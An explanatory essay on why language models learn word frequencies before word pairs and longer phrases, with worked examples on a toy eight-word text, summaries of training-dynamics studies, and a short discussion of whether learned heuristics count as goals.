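# Why Statistical Predictors Learn Trivial Heuristics First, and Whether Such Heuristics Are Goals

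## How does a text predictor learn, and what counts as a heuristic?

A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set most of these weights by training the model to predict the next word throughout an enormous body of text. Models tend to learn simple regularities before complicated ones. For example, the predictions of the four models in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) were close to plain word frequencies early in training and moved away from them later. Some of these early rules may stay in a model permanently. A rule that survived because it reduced error can look like a goal, and researchers disagree about whether to call it one.

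### Predicting the next word

In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) compare text prediction to a game that goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon. A player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and learns the right answer after every wrong guess. Some parts of a text are much easier to predict than others. In Shannon's example, which used letters, the player guessed the first three letters of "room" wrong but then got the "m" right.

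Pretraining, the first and largest training phase of a language model, is this game at scale. The model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens are close to whole words, but a 12-word German title in the same textbook breaks into 27 tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. After each prediction, the model receives the true text before it predicts the next token, so a bad prediction does not make the later ones worse.

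At each position the network computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. A function with the name softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results:

p(word) = exp(logit of the word) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

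The probabilities are all above zero and add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

Training then measures how bad a prediction was by its loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. It is 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for a half and 2 bits for a quarter, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. In the example, the loss is about 1.2 bits if the next word is "all" and about 3.6 bits if it is "that". The average loss over all positions is called the cross-entropy loss.

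Accuracy, a cruder measure, is the share of positions where the model's most probable word is the one that came next. If "all" follows, that position counts as a hit, just as it would if the model had given "all" a probability of 0.99.

### Predictors that only count

Long before neural networks became dominant, engineers predicted text by counting. An n-gram is a run of n words, and an n-gram predictor uses only the previous n minus 1 words to predict the next one. The simplest, the unigram predictor, ignores context and gives each word a probability equal to its share of the training text. A bigram predictor uses the previous word. Trott's *How a model got its weights* gives the example of "that iguana", where the probability of "iguana" after "that" is the number of times "that iguana" occurs divided by the number of times "that" occurs. A trigram predictor does the same with the previous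 two words.

Jurafsky and Martin trained unigram, bigram and trigram predictors on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The predictors' perplexities were 962, 170 and 109, respectively. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, so the losses were roughly 9.9, 7.4 and 6.8 bits. The first word of context reduces the loss by about 2.5 bits, and the second by only about 0.6.

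These returns shrink partly because there is less data for longer contexts. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, 29,066 of them distinct. Those distinct words could form about 844 million pairs, but the text can contain at most about one in a thousand of them. Only six continuations of "It cannot be" occur in the whole corpus. A raw table of counts gives every other continuation a probability of zero, even if it is good English, so engineers use smoothing, which shifts a little probability to combinations missing from the table.

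### An eight-word text

A very small artificial text makes the arithmetic exact. Its vocabulary has eight words: "the", four nouns A, B, C and D, and three more words that never occur. The text alternates "the" with the nouns in a fixed cycle, without end:

the A the B the C the D the A the B …

Four predictors, each with access to more information than the one above it, do as follows.

| Predictor | Loss where "the" comes next | Loss where a noun comes next | Average loss | Accuracy |
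|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits | 12.5% |
| Word frequencies (unigram) | 1 bit | 3 bits | 2 bits | 50% |
| Previous word (bigram) | 0 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit | 62.5% |
| Previous two words (trigram) | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 100% |

Uniform guessing gives each of the eight words a probability of 1/8, for a loss of 3 bits on every prediction. All eight words tie for the top guess, so the predictor picks one at random and is right one time in eight.

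The word-frequency predictor gives "the" a probability of 1/2 and each noun 1/8. The nouns also had 1/8 under uniform guessing, so the entire gain comes from moving to "the" the 3/8 that uniform guessing assigned to the three unused words. The top guess is now always "the", and it is right half the time.

One word of context is enough to determine whether the next word is a noun or "the". "The" always follows a noun, but each of the four nouns has a probability of 1/4 after "the", so the predictor's loss there is 2 bits and its guess is right a quarter of the time. Two words of context determine the next word completely. For example, B always follows "A the".

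Each row below the first gives the lowest average loss a predictor can reach with the information it has. This minimum is the entropy of the text given that information, and a predictor reaches it when its probabilities equal the true ones. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate entropy with a race of eight horses. If all eight are equally likely to be the right bet, naming one takes 3 bits; if the chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and four times 1/64, an efficient code needs only 2 bits on average. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) explains that the lowest loss a unigram predictor can reach is the entropy of the word frequencies. The minimum for a predictor with more context is never higher than that.

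The loss falls by exactly 1 bit at each step down the table, while accuracy rises by 37.5 points, then 12.5, then 37.5. The middle step is small because half of its gain falls on positions where "the" comes next. The predictor's top guess was already right there, so raising its probability from one half to certainty lowers the loss but doesn't change the accuracy. Accuracy can therefore rise unevenly during training while the loss falls evenly, and the reverse can happen too. The bigram predictor's loss of 1 bit is also an average over positions that it predicts perfectly and positions where it has only a one-in-four chance of being right. Trott makes the same point about loss curves for real models, which combine many things that a model may learn at different times.

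Simple predictors do better on the toy text than on ordinary prose. In Jurafsky and Martin's book, "the" makes up about 6% of the words, compared with 50% in the toy text, so a predictor that always guessed "the" would be right only about 6% of the time. No predictor reaches a loss of zero on ordinary prose, because people do not write in fixed cycles.

### Where gradient descent leads

A table of counts gets its probabilities by division, but a neural network has to find its weights by trial and correction, using a method called gradient descent. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a hiker in a canyon who wants to reach the river and repeatedly looks in every direction, finds the steepest way down, and takes a step. The hiker's position is the current setting of the weights, the height of the ground is the loss, and the gradient is the slope in each direction. The length of each step depends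 on a setting called the learning rate. For a simple predictor, the ground has a single lowest point, and the hiker will reach it if the steps are not too long, but this is not guaranteed for networks with many layers.

For cross-entropy, the slope for each logit is the predicted probability of that word minus the truth, which is 1 if the word came next and 0 if it did not. Suppose a predictor for the eight-word text has one adjustable logit per word and no access to context, and all eight logits start at zero, so it guesses uniformly. Averaged over the text, the slope is 1/8 − 1/2 = −3/8 for "the", 1/8 − 1/8 = 0 for each noun, and 1/8 for each unused word. A step downhill therefore raises the logit of "the", lowers those of the unused words, and leaves those of the nouns unchanged. One step with a learning rate of 1 reduces the loss from 3 bits to about 2.75. The steps shrink as the predictions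 approach the word frequencies, where the average slope for every word is zero.

The process settles on the frequencies because of a general identity. *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) contains a short proof that the expected loss is the sum of the entropy of the true distribution, which no predictor can reduce, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution is from the true one. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For uniform guessing on the eight-word text, treated as a prediction of word frequencies, the loss consists of 2 bits of entropy and 1 bit of divergence. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true distribution. By the identity above, logarithmic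 loss is strictly proper.

Training on cross-entropy pushes a model toward the right share for every word, including rare ones, and pushes it back when it overstates the most common one. Popular accounts are therefore imprecise when they say, as they often do, that a model first learns to "always say the most common word". A predictor that did this literally would give "the" a probability of 1 and every noun a probability of 0. Its loss on the first noun would be infinite, and so would its average loss. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) excludes this case from its formula for unigram cross-entropy by requiring that every word which occurs have some probability. Softmax cannot output an exact zero from finite logits, but probabilities close to zero can still produce a high loss. If a predictor gives "the" 90% and splits the rest evenly among the four nouns, its average loss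 is about 2.7 bits. At 99% for "the", the average loss is about 4.3 bits, well above the 3 bits of uniform guessing. Its accuracy is 50% in both cases, the same as that of the predictor with the correct frequencies.

A unigram predictor follows the rule "always say the most common word" under greedy decoding, which takes only the top guess at each step, so it prints "the the the the" without end. Under sampling, which draws each word at random according to its probability, the same predictor prints "the" about half the time, with nouns scattered among the rest. Dividing all the logits by a temperature below 1 before the softmax gives results in between, because it sharpens the distribution. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of "the" rises from 50% to 80%. The weights are identical in all of these cases. Accuracy also depends only on the top guess, and it would make a poor training signal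 for gradient descent because a tiny change in a logit almost never changes which word is on top.

### Heuristics, proxies and goals

A heuristic is a simple rule, learned from data, that improves prediction on average but fails in some cases. Examples are "give 'the' half the probability" and "after 'the', expect a noun". A model can also learn more harmful heuristics from real text. Jurafsky and Martin note that a model trained on many sentences like "The professor said that he" may learn to link professors only with male pronouns. If the training text mostly pairs them that way, the link lowers the loss, but it leads the model to predict the wrong pronoun when the professor is a woman.

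An *instrumental* heuristic is a heuristic that training keeps because it lowers the loss. The phrase is a description, not an established technical term. In philosophy and in writing on AI safety, "instrumental" usually describes a means that an agent chooses for the sake of an end. Here it describes only the heuristic's role in training. The heuristic serves to reduce the loss in the way that a thick coat serves to keep an animal warm, and the system need not represent the loss or a purpose.

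A proxy is something that accompanies the trained-for result in training but may not accompany it elsewhere. In the eight-word text, the pair "A the" is always followed by B. If the cycle of nouns is then reversed, so that D follows A, C follows D, and so on, the word-frequency predictor still has a loss of 2 bits and the previous-word predictor still has a loss of 1, because neither depends on the order of the nouns. The predictor with two words of context, which previously made no errors, now gives zero probability to every noun that appears, so its accuracy drops to 50% and its loss becomes infinite. Its more specific rule was better as long as the text stayed the same, but it was impossible to tell from the training loss which rules would still work after the change.

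A goal is a result that a system adjusts its methods to achieve when circumstances change. By this definition, the table of two-word contexts does not have the goal of predicting correctly, because it keeps predicting B after "A the" when the cycle reverses, even though that prediction is now wrong. More training would correct the table, but the training procedure would be making the adjustment, not the predictor. Large language models are a harder case because they can use earlier text in the prompt to improve their predictions without any change to their weights, which Jurafsky and Martin call in-context learning. Such a model might well pick up the reversed cycle after a few rounds. Whether this kind of adjustment is enough for a goal depends on how strictly the word is defined, and philosophers and AI researchers define it differently.

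## What do language models learn first?

Language models learn word frequencies first, then pairs of neighbouring words, then longer runs of words. Researchers found this order by saving copies of a model at different points in training and comparing each copy's predictions with those of simple counting models. The order has held in several kinds of network with between 14 million and 12 billion weights. The studies below all used English text, and their models are much smaller than the largest ones in use.

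### From letters to words

In an early demonstration, Karpathy (2015) trained an LSTM on Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and sampled its output every 100 iterations (weight updates). An LSTM is a kind of recurrent network, which reads text one item at a time and carries a running memory forward. This one predicted single characters, so it had to learn which sequences of characters form words.

At iteration 100 the output was a jumble that began "tyntd-iafhatawiaoihrdemot", but spaces already divided it into pieces of roughly word length. Quotation marks and full stops appeared by iteration 300. By 500 the network could spell short, common words such as "we", "He" and "and", though many longer words were still nonsense, as in "He stutn co des". By 2,000 it produced "Why do what that day," and attributed the line to Natasha, with correct spelling and punctuation but no meaning. Karpathy concluded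 that the network first learned to separate words with spaces, then learned short words, then longer ones, and only much later themes that span several words.

This was a single run, which Karpathy judged by eye. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2016) measured how much context improves prediction on the same novel. A counting model's loss fell from 2.40 to 1.23 when its context grew from one character to five, but only to 1.20 with twenty. Most of what a counting model can gain from context therefore comes from the last few characters, which are enough to learn spelling but not to follow a plot. The best recurrent network reached a loss of 1.08. The largest networks took up 11 megabytes and the twenty-character model 3 gigabytes, so the networks can't have stored the same table of counts.

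### Measuring the distance from word frequencies

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen measured the resemblance to counting models directly. They trained two LSTMs and two Transformers. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, can use many words of the text at once instead of processing them one by one. One Transformer was modeled on GPT-2, which predicts each word from the earlier ones, and the other on BERT, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. At about 200 points in training, Chang and Bergen computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each model's predictions and the unigram and bigram distributions.

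After an early stage in which the four models' predictions resembled overall word frequencies, the predictions moved away from those frequencies while still getting closer to the bigram distribution. Later, they moved away from the bigram distribution too.

The early resemblance to word frequencies does not seem to be only a by-product of getting better. Any improving predictor will give common words more probability, but the models moved away from the word frequencies while they were still improving, which a by-product would not explain. The LSTM's loss on the word "lollipop" is further evidence. With a vocabulary of 30,004 tokens, uniform guessing gives every token a loss of 14.9 bits. "Lollipop" is rarer than one token in 30,004, so a model that predicts it at its true frequency has a higher loss on it than one that guesses uniformly. Early in training, the LSTM's loss on "lollipop" moved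 toward this higher value. If the LSTM had first learned which contexts "lollipop" appears in, its loss on the word would have fallen instead.

Word frequency also almost entirely determined when the models learned each word. Chang and Bergen tracked 611 words from a checklist of child vocabulary and counted a word as learned when the model's loss on it had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to its lowest value. Frequency alone accounted for 91% to 94% of the variation in when the models learned different words, but only about 1% for children. The models' first words included "the", "and" and "of", and their last included "giraffe" and "popsicle". Children's first words included "ball" and "woof".

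The two Transformers had no built-in preference for the previous word over more distant ones, because they had to learn from scratch what each position meant. They still went through a bigram stage, so the cause may be the prediction task more than the network's design.

### What the stages look like as text

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five GPT-2 models with 124 million weights each and extended the comparison to runs of five words. The models' predictions were closest to word frequencies around step 1,000, and then to predictions based on runs of two, three, four and five words, in that order. (A step, like Karpathy's iteration, is one update of the weights.) The models also completed 100 pieces of text at each stage. The table shows one model's continuation of "This is" next to measurements over all the completions.

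| Step | Tokens seen | Continuation of "This is" | Measured over all completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | "469 gush liqueur Defense trophies Jakarta …" | Random tokens |
| 100 | 3.3 million | A long row of commas | 99.8% of tokens are "the", a comma or a full stop |
| 1,000 | 33 million | "a few of the first of the same of the world's …" | 86.5% contain "of the first" |
| 10,000 | 330 million | "a great way to make a difference in your life." | 10.8% repeat a three-word phrase at least three times |
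| 100,000 | 3.3 billion | "a very important part of the process of getting your business off the ground." | 6.0% do so |
| 1,000,000 | 33 billion | "a great opportunity to own a beautiful home …" | 4.7% do so |

The model's probabilities at step 100 were less lopsided than the 99.8% suggests, because Chang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which exaggerates differences in probability. At that temperature, if the model gives one word four times the probability of another, that word is sampled about 100 times as often.

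*How an LLM becomes more coherent as we train it* (Thomas, 2026) shows the frequency stage without this sharpening. Thomas trained a GPT-2-style model with 163 million weights and sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. At step 617, after about 61 million tokens, the model continued "Every effort moves you" with text like "and to was, in the, a, The", which resembles random draws from a table of word frequencies. At step 1,234 the output contained phrases like "take the rest of the mainstay", and a third of the way through training it was fairly coherent. The samples come from one run and one prompt, so they illustrate the order of learning but are weak evidence for it.

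The stages overlap. At step 1,000, when the predictions of Chang and colleagues' models were most similar to word frequencies, the models were already generating phrases such as "of the first". This is possible because the correlation with word frequencies covers the probabilities of a million tokens, while text sampled at low temperature depends mostly on the model's top few guesses. Those guesses can depend on the previous word before most of the other probabilities do.

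### When single tokens improve

The average loss in these runs fell smoothly, but the loss on individual tokens often did not. Chang and colleagues tracked a million tokens, each in its own context, through 222 checkpoints per run. The loss on many tokens suddenly dropped or rose, and tended to do so at similar points in all five runs. In the median case, a token's curve in one run was closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of the other tokens. The runs started from different random weights and saw the text in different orders, so neither can explain the shared jumps. Chang and colleagues infer that a model can learn some things only after it has learned others.

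As in the earlier experiment, frequency predicted when a model learned a token. It accounted for 76.3% of the variation in timing, and adding five other features raised this only to 78.1%. But frequency accounted for only 26.8% of the variation in final loss, which measures how well the model eventually predicted a token. The token's probability given the previous four tokens accounted for another 32.5 percentage points.

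An early drop in loss doesn't always mean that a model has learned something lasting. Some tokens that were very unlikely after the preceding four words seemed to be among the earliest learned. Chang and colleagues examined 122 of them and found that for 89%, the loss was lowest within the first 1,000 steps and then rose substantially. It rose as the model went from relying on frequency to using context that made other words more likely.

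### Context before word order

Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, tested grammar instead of raw predictions. They used BLIMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a correct sentence and one with a single error, such as "Galileo had talked to Bell" and "This car had talked to Bell". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The team compared models by their profile of scores across the 67 sets. Networks with different random starting weights had very similar profiles after 10,000 steps. The profiles of a small and a larger GPT-2 correlated above 0.9 when their overall performance was equal.

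To find out which cues the models used, the team built two limited versions of the small GPT-2. One averaged all the preceding words and ignored their order, an approach known as a bag of words. The other did the same with only the last five words. Early in training, the ordinary model's profile was more similar to those of both limited versions than to that of any n-gram model. Later the n-gram models became more similar. This suggests that the order of the preceding words mattered much less at first than which words they were.

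Context can affect how young models rank the sentences in a BLIMP pair, even though these models learn frequency first and often repeat a single word. Choshen and colleagues point out that the two sentences in a pair are almost identical. Even if frequency determines nearly all of a prediction, a slight influence from context can decide which sentence gets the higher probability.

Word frequency also clearly affected the scores. A unigram model scored 100% on seven of the 67 sets, 98.1% on an eighth, and 0% on eight others. From the start, the small GPT-2 succeeded on six of the eight sets where the unigram model did well. It also succeeded on four of the eight where the unigram model scored 0%, so it was already using more than frequency. On three of the remaining four, it began at 0% too. Guessing would have given 50%, so it was consistently choosing the wrong sentence, and its scores on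 these sets rose only later.

Some scores fell as training continued. In one set, a model can get every pair right by always preferring "he" or "she" to "himself" or "herself". The networks did well on this set early and then got worse, presumably because they stopped following that simple preference.

### The same order in 1,418 model instances

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) ran a much larger comparison of 1,418 model instances, each a model at one point in one training run.

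| Family | Kind of network | Weights | Runs | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Transformer | 14 million to 12 billion | 10 for each size up to 410 million, 1 for each larger size | The Pile, 300 billion tokens |
| Open-GPT2 | Transformer | 117 and 345 million | 4 for each size | OpenWebText |
| Parc | Transformer, Mamba and RWKV | 130 to 169 million | 6 for each kind | OpenWebText, about 2 billion tokens |

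Mamba and RWKV are newer alternatives to the Transformer. Both compress the text so far into a running summary, as an LSTM does. Michaelov and colleagues trained Parc models of all three kinds on the same text in the same order, so that any differences would come from the network. The differences were small. From step 80 onward, the log-probabilities of any two Parc models at the same step had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when the models were different kinds of network.

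The team tested the models on 77,999 web sentences that did not appear in the training texts. They cut each sentence off before a chosen word and recorded the log-probability that each model instance gave to that word. They then calculated the word's n-gram probabilities, for runs of one to five words, from counts in the training text. If a run never occurs there, the method drops its earliest word and multiplies the shorter run's probability by 0.4. For example, if "sat on the old sofa" never occurs, the method takes the fraction of occurrences of "on the old" that are followed by "sofa" and multiplies it by 0.4. If "on the old sofa" never occurs either, the method shortens the run again.

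In every model family, the correlation with word frequency peaked first, followed by the correlations with longer runs of words, in order of length. As the models came to match longer runs, they matched shorter ones less, and this decline was steeper in larger models.

### Three heuristics and three phases

These correlations are hard to interpret separately because the measures overlap. A word that is common overall is also likely to be common after any particular four words. The team therefore used a regression, which estimates the contribution of each measure while holding the others fixed:

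log p(model) ≈ a + b₁ × log p(word) + b₂ × log p(word after the previous four) + b₃ × similarity

Similarity measures how close a word is in meaning to the words before it. It compares the word's embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the contexts the word usually appears in, with an average of the preceding words' embeddings. The team put all the variables on a common scale so that the three coefficients, b₁ to b₃, are comparable.

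The coefficients went through the same three phases in every family:

- **Phase 1.** The coefficient for word frequency rises sharply from about zero to its peak. Similarity rises too, but the coefficient for five-word runs stays flat or dips slightly below zero.
- **Phase 2.** The coefficient for word frequency falls while the one for five-word runs climbs steeply.
- **Phase 3.** All three change more slowly and begin to level off.

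The early rise of similarity fits with Choshen and colleagues' bag-of-words stage, since a plain average of word meanings also ignores word order.

The order of the phases was more consistent than their timing. Larger Pythia models generally entered them earlier than smaller ones, but in the Open-GPT2 family the smaller model entered them earlier. The amount of text did not determine the timing either. Models trained on OpenWebText saw about a quarter as many tokens per step as the Pythia models, yet they generally reached the phases in fewer steps.

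Michaelov and colleagues report that the three heuristics explain up to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. This share, called R², is 1 if the formula reproduces every difference between words and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average. Depending on the model, R² peaked at between 0.86 and 0.98, when the coefficient for word frequency was highest, so the 98% describes an immature model near the end of phase 1. R² then fell sharply, but stayed above 0.5 even in the largest models. The results were almost the same on 39,474 sentences that the team had not used to fit the regression, and when they took the n-gram counts from a text the model had not been trained on.

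### What a high R² means

A high R² means only that the model's probabilities and those of the heuristics rise and fall together across words, not that they are equal. In the eight-word text of the previous section, the predictor that gave "the" 99% and split the rest among the nouns has log-probabilities that correlate perfectly with those of the true word frequencies, yet its loss is more than twice that of a predictor that uses the true frequencies. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a stricter measure that would show the difference.

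R² is also weak evidence of what happens inside the network. A predictor that worked entirely from grammar and meaning would still give common words and phrases high probabilities, because they occur more often. Chang and colleagues similarly note that a model may reach the same loss on a token at two different times, once by relying on frequency and once by subtler reasoning. Researchers have to examine a network's internal computations to show that it contains a rule for word frequencies or word pairs. In some Transformers, they have found circuits for word pairs that a regression on outputs could not have revealed.

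The unexplained part can also matter more than its size suggests. Most words are fairly easy to predict from frequency and nearby words, so a model can closely match the heuristics overall and still differ on the few words that depend on knowledge or on much earlier text.

### Model size, frequency bias and benchmarks

Small models stay closer to word frequencies than large models do. In phase 2, their frequency coefficient falls less and their coefficient for five-word runs rises less. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity for more complex relations between words.

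R² fell furthest in the largest Pythia models, which were also pulling ahead on standard tests in the final phase. These tests included science questions and LAMBADA, in which a model must predict a word from a broad stretch of preceding text. Michaelov and colleagues take this to suggest that models begin to do well on such tests only after passing through the n-gram stage. The timing is consistent with this, but the team did not try to prevent or shorten the stage, so it is unclear whether the later gains depend on it. BLIMP is a partial exception, since Choshen and colleagues found that some of its sets are easy from the start.

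Word frequency kept some influence throughout training. Even late on, its coefficient stayed positive after the regression accounted for five-word runs. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the models give common words too much probability relative to those runs. But counts of five-word runs are sparse. If a common word fits a context but never followed the preceding four words in training, the counts will understate its probability, and a model that gives it more may be right. The positive coefficient therefore shows a bias relative to the counts, but not necessarily an error. Earlier experiments that Michaelov and colleagues cite are better evidence of error, because larger models still predicted common phrases where the context required something else.

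The study's design limits how far these results generalise. The n-grams stop at five words, so the regression can't test whether the models' predictions resemble those of longer n-grams. Each word has only one embedding, whatever its meaning in context. The test sentences had no capitalised words after the first, which excludes most names. The Mamba and RWKV models were small, and their training stopped after 4,000 steps. Even the largest Pythia model is far below the current scale. Llama 3.1 405B has about 34 times as many weights and was trained on about 50 times as much text.

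Michaelov and colleagues suggest that every network trained to predict the next word may have to pass through these stages. The similarity between such different networks supports this, but all of them learned mainly from English, where word order is fairly rigid and the previous word helps a lot in predicting the next. Training networks on a language with freer word order would be a harder test.

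## Why does word frequency come first?

Statistical predictors learn word frequency first because every position in a text provides evidence about it, while evidence about what follows "It cannot be" appears only where those three words occur. Gradient descent changes a weight most when many examples push it in the same direction, so predictors learn frequencies faster than anything that depends on context. This argument is exact for simple predictors, but for deep networks it relies on experiments and on theorems about simplified networks. It also applies less cleanly to the training methods developers use.

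### Adding up the gradient

Take a predictor that computes each word's logit as the sum of two adjustable numbers. One is a shared score, which applies everywhere. The other is a context score, which applies only after one particular previous word. Since the gradient on a logit is the predicted probability minus the truth, and the shared score is in use at every position, its average gradient is

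mean predicted probability of the word − frequency of the word

The context score is in use only where its context occurs, so its average gradient is

share of positions with that context × (predicted probability there − true probability there)

The gradient on the shared score is the sum of the context gradients over all contexts. In the eight-word text "the A the B the C the D …", an untrained predictor gives every word a probability of 1/8. The first gradients are shown below in 64ths. A negative gradient means that training raises the score.

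| Next word | Context score after "the" | Context score after any one noun | Shared score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | +4 | −7 | −24 |
| Each noun | −4 | +1 | 0 |
| Each unused word | +4 | +1 | +8 |

The largest context gradient is −7/64, for "the" after a noun. The four nouns together outweigh the single opposing entry, so the shared score for "the" has a gradient of −24/64, or −3/8, the same as in a predictor without context. That is more than three times the largest context gradient.

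The shared score moves so fast at first that it makes some predictions worse. For example, the text never contains "the the", but with a learning rate of 1, the probability of "the" after another "the" rises from 12.5% to 17% on the first step and reaches nearly 25% on the fifth. It takes twelve steps for each of the nouns, the only words that ever follow "the", to become more probable than "the" in that position. The predictor has therefore gone through a partial word-frequency stage. The probability stays well below the 50% that a pure word-frequency predictor would give because this text has only five contexts, all of them common.

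Ordinary text contains a huge number of contexts, most of them rare. The gradient on any of a context's scores can't exceed the context's share of the text, so if a context occurs once in 100,000 words, each of those gradients is at most 1/100,000. Specific word pairs can be even rarer. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) estimates that in a vocabulary of 30,000, the rarest word follows itself about once in a billion tokens. In contrast, *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) reports that the most frequent GPT-2 token makes up about 3.7% of OpenWebText. An untrained model with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives that token a probability of 0.002%, so the first gradient on its shared score is about −0.037. In size, that is 3,700 times the limit for the one-in-100,000 context.

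Once the predictions match the word frequencies, the shared gradients are zero and only the context gradients remain, so the model can then learn from context. The shared scores do not interfere with that learning. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, points out that a word's shared score settles when the *average* prediction for that word over all contexts equals the word's frequency. A model that predicts every context perfectly also meets this condition.

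### The optimal constant solution

In a real network, all contexts share the same layers of weights instead of having separate scores, so the sums above do not apply directly. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) studies what such networks learn first. The optimal constant solution is the best prediction a model can make while ignoring its input. If the loss is the squared difference between prediction and truth, this is the average of the correct outputs. For cross-entropy on text, it is the unigram distribution.

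The mathematics is for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one table of weights after another and do nothing else. A single table could compute the same result, but the layers change how the network learns, because the growth of each layer's weights depends on the size of the others. Under certain conditions the correlation between inputs and outputs splits into separate patterns, and the network learns each at its own speed. A number called the singular value, s, measures the strength of a pattern. With uncorrelated inputs of equal strength, the amount a two-layer network has learned of a pattern by time t is

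a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1) × exp(−2st/τ))

where a₀ is the small amount present at the start and τ depends on the learning rate. The curve is S-shaped: nearly flat, then steep, then flat again as a(t) approaches s. Since s is also in the exponent, strong patterns rise earlier. Suppose two patterns have singular values of 2 and 1, and both start at 0.001. When the network has learned half of the stronger pattern, it has learned only about 4% of the weaker one.

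The order of learning therefore depends on which pattern is strongest. Rubruck and colleagues gave their networks bias terms, which are adjustable numbers that a layer adds to its result regardless of the input. The shared score in the eight-word example is a bias term on the output. A bias term on the input side acts like an extra input that always equals 1. It strengthens the pattern all examples share, even if the bias starts at zero, because early learning depends on whether the network can change the bias. A bias on the output layer has an immediate effect, while a bias on the input layer has to act through later weights that are still small.

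Theorem 1 in the same work gives conditions under which the constant pattern, "give the average output", must be the strongest. The conditions concern how much the inputs of each pair of training examples overlap, and how much their outputs overlap. If all the overlaps are positive, and each example has the same total overlap with the whole set, the constant pattern has a larger singular value than any other pattern. The proof uses the Perron–Frobenius theorem, by which the strongest pattern in a table of positive numbers is the one whose entries are all positive. The constant pattern has the same positive entry for every example, so it is the strongest, and the network learns it fastest.

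Text does not meet these conditions. Two positions have overlapping outputs only if the same word comes next, so most overlaps are zero. The totals are also unequal. In every eight positions of the eight-word text, a position followed by "the" matches four positions, including itself, while one followed by B matches only itself. The theorem also assumes squared error instead of cross-entropy. The theorem therefore does not prove that language models must learn word frequencies first, and the case for text depends more on the gradient sums and on experiments.

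Rubruck and colleagues ran several such experiments with convolutional networks, which recognise images by sliding small filters over them. In one task, each of eight handwritten digits had a set of labels, and some labels applied to several digits. Early in training, the networks gave much the same output for every image, and that output moved close to the average of the labels before the networks began to tell the digits apart. The same happened with small colour photographs and with 40 attributes of celebrities' faces. The experiment most like predicting text used cross-entropy loss and two digits, one twice as frequent as the other. These networks started near the optimal constant solution and still moved closer to it before learning to tell the digits apart.

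### Frequency without a bias term

Rubruck and colleagues found that removing the bias terms from a linear network removed the early stage. Removing them from convolutional networks did not, because images such as handwritten digits have many features in common, and these shared features act as a bias. When two inputs overlap, a training step on one also changes the prediction for the other, and the combined effect of the steps is to move all predictions toward the average output.

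To test this, the team placed each kind of digit in its own region of a larger picture, so that images of different digits no longer overlapped. Convolutional networks without bias terms had shown a strong early tendency toward the optimal constant solution with ordinary digits, but showed none with these images. This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism, since only the overlap between inputs changed.

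The algebra for a word predictor has the same form. Before each prediction, a language model condenses the context into a list of numbers, and each word has its own list of output weights to match against it. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, work out the first gradient for a linear model that starts from zero. For a word in a vocabulary of size c, the gradient on its output weights is

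(1/c) × average input − frequency × average input before that word

If the average context before a word is close to the average context overall, the gradient reduces to approximately (1/c − frequency) times the average input. This is the gradient on a shared score, applied along the direction that all inputs have in common. The predictor learns frequencies along that direction without needing a bias term. Such a direction is hard to avoid in text because most long contexts contain "the", commas and other very common tokens.

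Trained language models do store word frequencies in both ways. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) shows, by removing a bias term near the output of GPT-2 and BERT, that the term makes frequent words more probable and rare words less so. *The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports finding a direction for word frequency in the output weights of each model family it examined (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia), in models with 0.4 to 405 billion weights. This direction is a list of numbers that would make the model predict the unigram distribution if it were the model's entire summary of the context.

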